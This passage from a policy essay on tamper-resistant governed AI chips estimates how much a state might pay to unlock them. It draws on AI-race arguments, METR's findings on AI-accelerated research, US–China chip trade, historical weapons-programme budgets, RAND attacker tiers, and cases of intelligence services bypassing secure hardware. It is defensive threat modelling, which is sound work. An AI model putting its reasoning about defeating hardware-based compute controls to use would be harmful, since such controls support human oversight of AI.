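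"Most circumstances" is also a weak assurance because a governed chip, like a SIM card, can become more valuable to an attacker after it leaves the factory. If Δp were 0.1 points when the example fleet was installed, V would be $1 billion. A research breakthrough or a military crisis could raise Δp to five points and V to $50 billion without any change to the hardware. Even if the mechanism had worked for years, it might then fail during the few months when it mattered most.

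Petrie and colleagues set a higher standard in their overview of flexHEG, which appeared with the technical report. They write that the enclosures should resist "even highly-motivated nation states" and that automatic enforcement is meant partly for powerful states that can withstand punishment. An enclosure could meet the "most actors" standard and still fail this one.

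## What governments believe a lead in AI is worth

Both terms in the formula V = Δp × W depend on the assumption that a lead in AI could be decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He defines an AI as having a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". Other writers have since applied the term to governments that control such an AI.

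### From philosophy to defence policy

A government might value a decisive advantage differently than an AI would. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argued that people hold back from exploiting such an advantage for reasons that may not apply to an AI. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. A government that expects to show similar restraint may pay less for a decisive lead, but it may still pay a great deal to stop a rival it trusts less than itself from gaining one.

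A decisive advantage is also hard to achieve. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the holder might have to be safe from existing and future attacks. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy a rival's cities but still be unable to dominate that rival if it can fire back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead in AI could be militarily decisive. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead over the whole conflict, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that if AI compressed a century of military research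 into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. He considers arms control "extremely unstable" in such a race because each side would be tempted to break out first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two advantages that a lead in AI could bring. The first is "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, which would leave nuclear deterrence in place. The second is a "strategic monopoly", which would end nuclear deterrence, perhaps by revealing where every missile submarine was. W should be much larger for a strategic monopoly. They also expect officials in a tight race to accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of their own AI. A government willing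 to take that risk is unlikely to be deterred by having to spend $5 billion on breaking chips.

The two works recommend different policies. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to stay well ahead, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any open bid for a monopoly. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, Δp is smaller, because a state might unlock its chips and then lose the data centre to sabotage.

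The argument also appears in military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race to artificial general intelligence. But in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale observes that much thinking on AI policy simply assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI would let its owner disempower everyone else.

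### From chips to power

The argument has four steps: compute produces capability, capability speeds up AI research, faster research produces a lead, and the lead produces power over other countries. Because the probabilities of these steps multiply, disagreements about each one can add up to a large difference in V. Suppose W is $1 trillion and the unlocked chips raise a government's chance of having the best model by 20 percentage points. If the government thinks the three remaining steps have chances of 50%, 50% and 20%, Δp is one point and V is $10 billion. If it thinks each has an 80% chance, Δp is about ten points and V is about $102 billion.

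Large training runs need many chips, but AI progress also depends on algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and that within a few years the American lead in algorithms might be worth as much as a cluster ten times the size. For a state whose algorithms were ten times less efficient, the example fleet of 100,000 chips would do the work of only 10,000. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so new methods probably contributed.

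METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. As Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

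The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Foreign governments therefore have to judge the finding from weaker evidence, unless they can obtain the rest through espionage.

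Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements that get more out of each chip. If the two had contributed equally to past growth and compute kept growing at the same rate, the multipliers would have to grow three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Finding multipliers takes both researchers' labour, L, and computers for experiments, C. In a simple model where they matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

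√(L × C).

If C is fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

In this model, governed chips become more valuable as AI takes over research. While people do the work, doubling C alone raises the rate of discovery by about 41%. If AI systems running on the same kind of chip supply the labour, doubling the number of chips doubles both L and C, which doubles the rate of discovery. A state that unlocked a fleet of governed chips would then gain both AI researchers and the equipment they use.

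The model may overstate how much AI speeds up research, because it assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. A reader replying to Kwa, another METR researcher, pointed out that if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work takes half the time, even instant coding can only double output. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

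Faster research does not guarantee a longer lead. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its research doubles in speed, and its rival achieves the same doubling six months later. By then the gap equals a year of progress at the old pace, but the rival can now cover it in six months. The lead has doubled in capability but is still six months long. It lengthens only if the rival cannot copy the speed-up, for example because it lacks chips. METR's finding is about one company's pace and does not show that Anthropic has pulled away from its competitors.

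The claim that a lead in AI would produce power has the least evidence behind it, because no country has used one to dominate another. The Gulf War is an imperfect guide, because the coalition had already spent many years building its weapons and training people to use them. A government with a brilliant new weapon design would still have to manufacture the weapon and train people to use it before its rivals responded. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle argued that Iraqi mistakes were also essential to the one-sided result, because advanced weapons did so much damage only against an army that left itself exposed.

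### The case against a decisive lead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Their case rests on the delays between inventing new methods, developing useful products from them, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products. Adoption is often slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and production lines. If the same is true of AI, a laboratory could double its pace of invention without giving its country much of an advantage for years, and rivals would have that time to catch up.

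The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from the history of great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, more than by dominating the newest industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, helped by its many mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to use. Japan took much of the market for computer chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s without overtaking the United States. By this account, a government would do better to train engineers and use its chips to run AI for ordinary businesses than to stake its future on one secret training run.

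Rivals can also catch up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's finished version on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A state that spent $10 billion to be first might see its rivals get the same capability a year later for a small fraction of that amount.

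All of this suggests that Δp is low. If no lead can be decisive, Δp is zero however large W is, and the chips are worth only the revenue from their ordinary use.

The sceptics' case is weakest where adoption is easy. AI companies can use their own models the day they finish them, and METR's finding suggests that this has already made a large difference at Anthropic. A cyberattack might likewise need only a small team and no change to the wider economy. Falling costs also help a covert attacker, since a smaller unlocked fleet can do what once took a large one. Present evidence favours the believers on the speed of research and the sceptics on whether a lead can be turned into domination. A government deciding whether to attack would have to guess how long the delay between faster research and domination would be.

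### What governments say

American statements often resemble Aschenbrenner's argument. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a commission advising Congress had already proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Taken literally, these statements imply a W of trillions of dollars.

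China's official plans put more weight on adoption. A 2017 State Council plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but the council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting AI into industry, public services and daily life. Its targets for the penetration of AI devices and agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This focus on adoption is closer to Ding's view of national power than to a race for one decisive system.

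Such statements are easy to make, and officials may exaggerate a threat to win a budget or play down an ambition to avoid alarming a rival. Choices that cost money or give up an advantage are better evidence of what a government believes, although they usually have several possible explanations.

### What governments do

Both governments have spent heavily on chip manufacturing. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $53 billion for the semiconductor industry, and in 2024 China set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. These sums support whole industries that also make chips for cars and phones. If either government had thought that 100,000 AI chips were worth $50 billion, we would expect it to have spent far more. But private companies were already paying for most new AI data centres, so a government that values compute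 highly may still see no need to pay for it.

Export controls have a more direct price, because the United States gives up sales. Until January 2026, when it began reviewing applications case by case, it effectively presumed it would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 officials approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million the companies had applied to sell. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government lists as Chinese military companies.

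At $40,000 each, the approved H200 chips would sell for about $35 billion. Suppose officials counted the whole price as a gain to the United States and weighed it only against the strategic harm. Approval then made sense only if they put the harm below $40,000 a chip, or $4 billion for 100,000 chips. If the United States would pay $1 trillion to prevent a decisive Chinese lead, officials must have thought that 100,000 H200s raised China's chance of gaining such a lead by less than 0.4 percentage points.

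Officials may also have hoped that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. If so, they could have approved the sales even if they estimated the harm to be somewhat higher. The low figure also applies only to older chips. The United States still refuses to sell China the B300, despite the high prices that dealers there ask. That refusal fits a belief that the newest chips have a strategic value well above their price.

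American officials do not all agree. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee later used special powers to publish the normally confidential licensing records. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat expects Nvidia to face more questions in 2027. A change in who controls the policy could therefore suddenly change the apparent American value of V.

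More surprisingly, China turned away most of the chips it had permission to buy. In July, Chinese officials planned to let companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained why they needed them, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

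If those H200s perform like H100s, together they could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about half a day. V is $100,000 a chip when W is $1 trillion and the example fleet adds one point. At that value, the H200s would be worth $60 billion to the Chinese government. A government that accepted this valuation and cared about nothing else would have let them in immediately.

Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training compute while staying focused on self-sufficiency. Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, and a foreign supplier can stop selling in a crisis. The Straits Times also mentions cybersecurity concerns. A chip with a hidden means of tracking or disabling it would be less valuable to a state that had to rely on it in a conflict.

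China may also have lost less compute by holding back imports than the stockpile suggests. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, where the company might still be able to use it. China's choice is therefore hard to reconcile with a belief that a decisive lead was months away and that these chips would secure it. The choice is compatible with a very high W if the race lasts ten years, because a domestic chip industry would then be worth more than a large delivery of foreign chips.

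The United States also restricted its own companies in June 2026. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Officials clearly regarded these models as a security matter. But the episode can't be used to estimate V, because the companies bore most of the cost and a developer may still use a withdrawn model for research. The government's willingness to give up nearly three weeks of commercial use by a leading American company does suggest that it did not think every week of adoption might decide the race.

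Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that looser export controls and commercial deals depart from the security response Aschenbrenner predicted. Neither government has yet acted as if the largest estimates of V applied to the chips it could most easily buy or withhold.

### Planning for the attacker's estimate

The table gives illustrative values for the example fleet under four sets of beliefs.

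| What the government believes | Δp | W | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead in AI can be decisive | 0 | Any amount | 0, apart from ordinary use |
| The race will be long and the chips are behind the frontier | 0.1 points | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| A lead of a few years could be decisive | 1 point | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| A close rival may gain a strategic monopoly within months | 5 points | $10 trillion | $500 billion |

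A well-informed official could defend any of these rows today. The recent choices of the United States and China fit the first two best, at least for H200s, while American rhetoric fits the last two. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a government that thought a decisive lead was worth 1% of that output for ten years would put W at $3 trillion. A government that feared for its country's survival might not accept any upper limit on W.

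An attacker acts on its own estimate, even if it is wrong. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right and the true Δp is zero. A government that believes Δp is five percentage points, with W at $1 trillion, would still be willing to spend up to $50 billion to unlock the chips. The defender's more accurate estimate would not deter the attack, though the attacker would gain less than it hoped. The attack could still do serious harm, since rivals who shared the attacker's mistake might abandon the agreement and start racing.

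Designing for the average belief is also a mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a government puts V at $3 billion and a 20% chance that it puts V at $50 billion. The average is $12.4 billion, so chips that cost $13 billion to break would seem strong enough, but there is still a 20% chance that the government would find them well worth attacking.

The defender cannot easily tell which belief a government holds, because even people with access to the same evidence disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A foreign ministry with only the public version would have had even more room to reach its own conclusion.

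Beliefs can also change much faster than hardware. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Then METR published its estimate of about two times, and Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. A government could revise its view just as abruptly. The chips' designer therefore has to plan for the highest value that a capable attacker might plausibly come to place on a lead in AI while the chips remain useful.

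## What states have paid for strategic technology

No government has published what it would pay for a lead in AI, but past spending on technologies that governments thought would decide a war or a rivalry gives some idea of an attacker's budget. The two best-documented programmes each cost about 0.4% of national output in their peak years. In an economy of $20 trillion, roughly the size of China's, that would be $80 billion, or 20 times the market value of the example fleet of 100,000 governed chips.

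| Programme | Cost | Peak share of output | Peak staff | Duration | Role of espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | About 129,000 | 1942–46 | Minor |
| Soviet bomb | No reliable figure | Unknown | Up to 460,000 | Mainly 1945–49 | Saved two or three years |
| Apollo | $19.4 billion | 0.4% | About 400,000 for all of NASA | 1960–73 | Minor |
| Pakistan's enrichment programme | About $450 million planned, including other weapons work | Perhaps 0.5% | No reliable figure | 1975 to mid-1980s | Supplied the centrifuge designs |
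| China's semiconductor drive | $96 billion in national funds alone | Uncertain | Thousands of engineers on one project | Since 2014 | Substantial, by Dutch accounts |

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

In 2008 prices, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion and Apollo about $98 billion. These costs and the American figures for share of output come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). About 129,000 people were working on the bomb in June 1944, according to Vincent Jones's official army history, *Manhattan* (1985). Roger Launius's *Apollo: A Retrospective Analysis* (1994) puts NASA's peak workforce at roughly 400,000, more than nine tenths of them employed by contractors.

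The first estimate for the atomic bomb was about $148 million, and the final cost was 15 times as high. Congress did not object, because almost nobody there knew what the money was for. In February 1944 its leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding. The high cost of breaking a chip's security deters an attacker only if the attacker knows it in advance. A government that expected to spend $500 million on unlocking chips might already have hired the engineers and promised results to its leader by the time it found that it needed $7.5 billion.

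Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) attributes more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending through the end of 1945 to the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The budget for an attack on chips might divide in a similar way. If the cost per chip is high, finding a flaw in the laboratory could take a small share of the money and exploiting it on 100,000 chips could take most of the rest.

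The Manhattan Project's managers did not know whether uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so they reduced the risk of failure by building plants for both. A well-funded attacker could likewise try several ways of breaking into a chip at once. If three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 66%.

### The Soviet bomb

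Soviet spies reported on the British and American bomb projects from 1941, but the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected their reports were a trick to lure the country into huge, useless spending. Hiroshima raised the leadership's estimate of the bomb's value within days, and Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, to ask for whatever he wanted. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of a history by David Holloway, the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the programme. Prisoners did much of the manual labour. The CIA's figure equals about 0.25% of the Soviet population, compared with about 0.1% of the American population for the Manhattan Project.

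The cost in money is much harder to establish. The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* describes two ways to estimate what another country spends. Analysts can reconstruct the budget in local currency, or they can estimate what the same plants would cost in the United States. The first method shows the program's share of national output, but the necessary documents may not be available. Neither method suits the Soviet economy, where planners set prices and prisoners did construction work, so the number of workers is probably the best measure of the Soviet effort.

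Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American bomb and an account of how it worked. But Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen secrets, only two or three years later than it did. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, gives most of the credit to Soviet physicists, who had done excellent nuclear research before the war. Copying the American design delayed their own, which they tested in 1951 and which was twice as powerful at about half the weight. The stolen design mainly provided confidence that the first test would work, which mattered to people who expected prison or execution if it failed.

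American planners assumed that the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a usable bomb. In Shamberg's view, they underestimated Soviet scientists and the state's ability to concentrate everything it had on one goal. Someone who judges a chip's security by what foreign laboratories have published could make the same mistake.

### Pakistan and China

Poor countries have also paid for strategic programmes. According to Pakistani accounts, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto approved about $450 million in 1975 for a weapons plan that included mining, processing and enriching uranium. This figure is much less reliable than the American ones because Pakistan has not published its financial records. Spread evenly over eight years, it comes to $56 million a year, or about 0.5% of the country's output in 1975.

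Pakistan gained more from espionage than the Soviet Union did. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan had few specialists and would have struggled to develop the machines from scratch. Its engineers still needed years to make the centrifuges run reliably, but by the mid-1980s the country could produce weapons-grade uranium.

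China's semiconductor drive is larger and harder to measure. The three phases of its national chip fund, set up in 2014, 2019 and 2024, have total capital of about 687 billion yuan, or $96 billion. That averages less than 0.1% of China's output a year since 2014. The fund may recover some of this money because it invests in companies, but the total leaves out local government support, cheap loans and tax breaks. DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy estimated in *Red Ink* (2022) that China spent at least 1.73% of its output on industrial policy of every kind in 2019. The share spent on chips probably lies between these figures and not close to either.

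More precise data may come from a new database of subsidies to 525 large manufacturing groups, described in Hsiao (2026), *OECD data show China-based semiconductor makers receive outsized industrial support*. Chinese spending seems unlikely to fall soon, since chips are the first priority in the government's plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

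One part of the drive closely resembles an attack on protected hardware. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. They sell for around $250 million each, and ASML has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

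The account rests mostly on two anonymous sources. It gives no total cost, but it does include the signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 offered in China's wider campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad. Paying 1,000 recruits the top bonus would cost $700 million, less than a fifth of the example fleet's market value. Dutch intelligence has also warned that China uses extensive espionage to obtain Western technology.

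Evidence from 2026 on China's progress in lithography is mixed. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has started producing an older type of lithography machine and is moving towards limited commercial use. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up has shown a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years, but that the prototype performs far too poorly to make chips commercially. Experts told Jo they doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought the publicity might be partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless.

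### Converting a precedent into a budget

To apply a precedent to a present economy, multiply its peak share of output, s, by the economy's annual output, Y:

annual budget = s × Y.

| Annual output | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $40 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| $20 trillion | $2 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| $30 trillion | $3 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion |

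Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, made the same calculation for the United States and got about $122 billion a year. Their higher figure of $244 billion is based on 0.8% of output, which was the peak share for all of NASA, not Apollo alone.

These are budgets for each programme's most expensive year. Multiplying them by the programme's length would overstate the total, because spending rose and fell quickly. Apollo's total was about 6.5 times its peak-year cost of $3 billion. If the Manhattan Project's peak was 0.4% of an economy of about $228 billion, its total was roughly 2.4 times the peak. In a $20 trillion economy, Apollo's pattern would give a total of about $520 billion and the Manhattan Project's about $190 billion.

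Adjusting the Manhattan Project's cost only for inflation gives a much lower figure than scaling it by share of output. The project cost $22 billion in 2008 prices, or about $33 billion in today's money, which is roughly what the same labour and materials would cost now. Share of output better measures the burden the government accepted, so it is more useful for estimating what a state might be willing to pay.

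Converting a past programme's share of federal spending into today's dollars assumes that a government would accept the same burden again. The Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending in its peak year, during a world war, while Apollo took 2.2% in peacetime. Applied to present federal spending of about $7 trillion, those shares come to $70 billion and $154 billion, so using Apollo as the comparison more than doubles the estimate. A sum converted at exchange rates also buys more labour in China than in the United States, because Chinese engineers usually cost less, but it does not buy more imported equipment.

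A more doubtful assumption is that the whole budget would go on unlocking chips. The Manhattan Project paid for everything from uranium ore to finished bombs, and a national AI programme would also have to pay for power stations, researchers and new chips. But a tenth of an $80 billion budget would still be $8 billion a year, twice the market value of the example fleet.

Spending on this scale is no longer unusual in the AI industry, where capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. $80 billion would buy 2 million chips at $40,000 each, so a state would spend that much on an attack only if it could not buy the chips.

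### RAND's highest attacker category

Security planners often use a much smaller figure for a state's budget. In a report on protecting AI models from theft, RAND (2024) divided attackers into five categories of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reuses the definitions.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
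| OC1 | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. The staff of these operations have expertise years ahead of anything public and can draw on infrastructure the state has built over decades. At $300,000 per person per year, $1 billion would pay 1,000 people for a little over three years, with nothing left for equipment. Still, $1 billion is a large budget for an intelligence operation. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations, and notes that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for its own in 2020.

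The categories describe attempts to steal model weights, which need to succeed only once because stolen weights can be copied. Unlocking a fleet, however, may require work on every chip. At $10,000 per chip, unlocking the example fleet would use up OC5's entire $1 billion budget, leaving nothing for finding the flaw. For a country with 2 million governed chips, $500 per chip would use up the same budget.

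RAND's analysis also mostly concerns a foreign state stealing in secret. RAND warns that a company is much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against it. A state that holds governed chips on its own soil starts with that advantage. The $1 billion also covers only one operation and leaves out much of what the state spent developing its tools, which it can reuse. OC5 is therefore a poor upper limit for a national programme. A country with an output of only $400 billion would exceed $1 billion within a year if it spent the same share of output as the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

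Price alone does not support Ansari's view that opening chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. At $100,000 a chip, unlocking the example fleet would cost $10 billion, or 0.05% of a $20 trillion economy, and a government that put V at $50 billion could easily justify that. Limited capacity is a stronger argument for Ansari's view. If each chip needed a week on a specialised machine, unlocking 100,000 in a year would take more than 1,900 machines running continuously, and trained operators.

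The OC5 budget will sometimes be far more than a state needs. If a $50 million search found a flaw in the licence software, and each chip then cost a few dollars to unlock, the state would need only about a twentieth of that budget.

### Programmes that governments abandoned

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because governments funded and finished them. An estimate based only on such cases will exaggerate what a typical government would pay. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), Philipp Bleek counted 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them started one, and ten acquired weapons.

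Taiwan and South Korea gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs, but cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan's programme lasted until 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of it. Both governments relied on the United States for protection, so continuing might have done them far more harm than the expense of the programmes.

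Sweden had the reactors, the scientists and a plausible reason to want a bomb, with the Soviet Union across the Baltic. It worked on one for about two decades before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Thomas Jonter's *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* (2016) shows that nuclear weapons competed with aircraft and other conventional forces for the defence budget, while opposition grew within the governing party.

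Strong rhetoric does not always lead to a large budget either. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge of Americans' lifetimes apart from preventing war. Yet the Congressional Research Service found that federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of output, a quarter of the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support projects too risky for private companies, ended in 1986 after oil prices fell and it lost the government's support. A programme to unlock chips could end the same way if compute became cheap.

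The Congressional Research Service attributes part of the difference in funding to the programs' goals. Energy policy had several goals, some of them conflicting, and its results had to appeal to private companies. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Unlocking a fleet of chips also has one clear goal and a government customer, which makes it easier to fund than energy research.

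The abandoned programmes lower the estimate for an average country more than for a great power. The United States and the Soviet Union finished their bombs, and China tested one in 1964 despite a recent catastrophic famine and the loss of Soviet help. None of the three depended on an ally that could make it stop. A designer worried about Taiwan's budget in the 1970s could reasonably have assumed a low limit, but it would be dangerous to assume the same of a state that can defend itself and believes its main rival is about to pull ahead.

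### What money could not hurry

Even a well-funded program can take many years. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but its machines did not make commercial chips until 2019, after it had spent billions of euros. China began its effort around 2019. If it succeeds in 2030, it will still have taken about 11 years, compared with ASML's 18, even with former ASML engineers, parts from older machines and proof that the method works.

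Skilled people were the scarcest resource. Reuters's sources thought that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. One Chinese institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. High pay can attract people who already have the skill, but training others takes years. About 100 recent graduates in the Chinese programme disassemble and reassemble lithography parts. A camera films each desk, and those who succeed receive bonuses. An attack on governed chips would probably draw on a similarly small group of specialists, many of whom may work for the companies that designed the chips.

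Some tools are just as hard to get. The Chinese prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because its builders have struggled to obtain optics as good as those from the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make. The team has used intermediary companies to buy restricted parts without revealing the final customer. This may work for a few components, but a state that needed hundreds of identical machines to process a fleet of chips would find it much harder to hide its orders, unless it could make the machines itself.

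Secrecy slows the work further by making it harder for engineers to learn from one another's mistakes. Recruits in Shenzhen received identity cards in false names, and Huawei keeps its teams so isolated that they do not know what the others are doing. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the stolen American research, so he had to pass off the ideas as his own.

Covert programmes may also fail because every extra member of staff is another possible leak. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing the programme in any year. A team of 100 would have about a 74% chance of staying secret for three years, but an OC5-sized team of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance. This calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which real leaks are not, and strict security can reduce them. The Manhattan Project employed 129,000 workers and stayed hidden from the American public, though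 not from Soviet intelligence. An overt adversary doesn't need secrecy, so the risk of exposure doesn't limit how many people it can hire.

The Soviet Union took four years to build its bomb after making it the top priority, and a delay that long could outlast a generation of AI chips. But if the next generation used the same security design, much of what attackers had learned would still apply, and they would already have paid most of the fixed cost of attacking the new chips.

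## How intelligence services have defeated secure hardware

A state that lacks the specialists and machines to open thousands of chips may look for someone who already holds the keys. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, said that cryptography is "typically bypassed, not penetrated" (quoted in The Intercept's 2015 report on stolen SIM-card keys). Intelligence services have bypassed the protection of secure equipment in at least five well-known cases.

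| Case | Assumption that failed | Known cost | Time hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The maker served its customers | $5.75 million to buy the company | About 50 years, with growing suspicion | Leaked internal histories |
| Moscow typewriters | Nobody had altered ordinary office equipment | Unknown | About 8 years | An ally's warning, then X-rays |
| Network equipment | A sealed box was as it had left the factory | Unknown | At least 4 years | Leaked documents |
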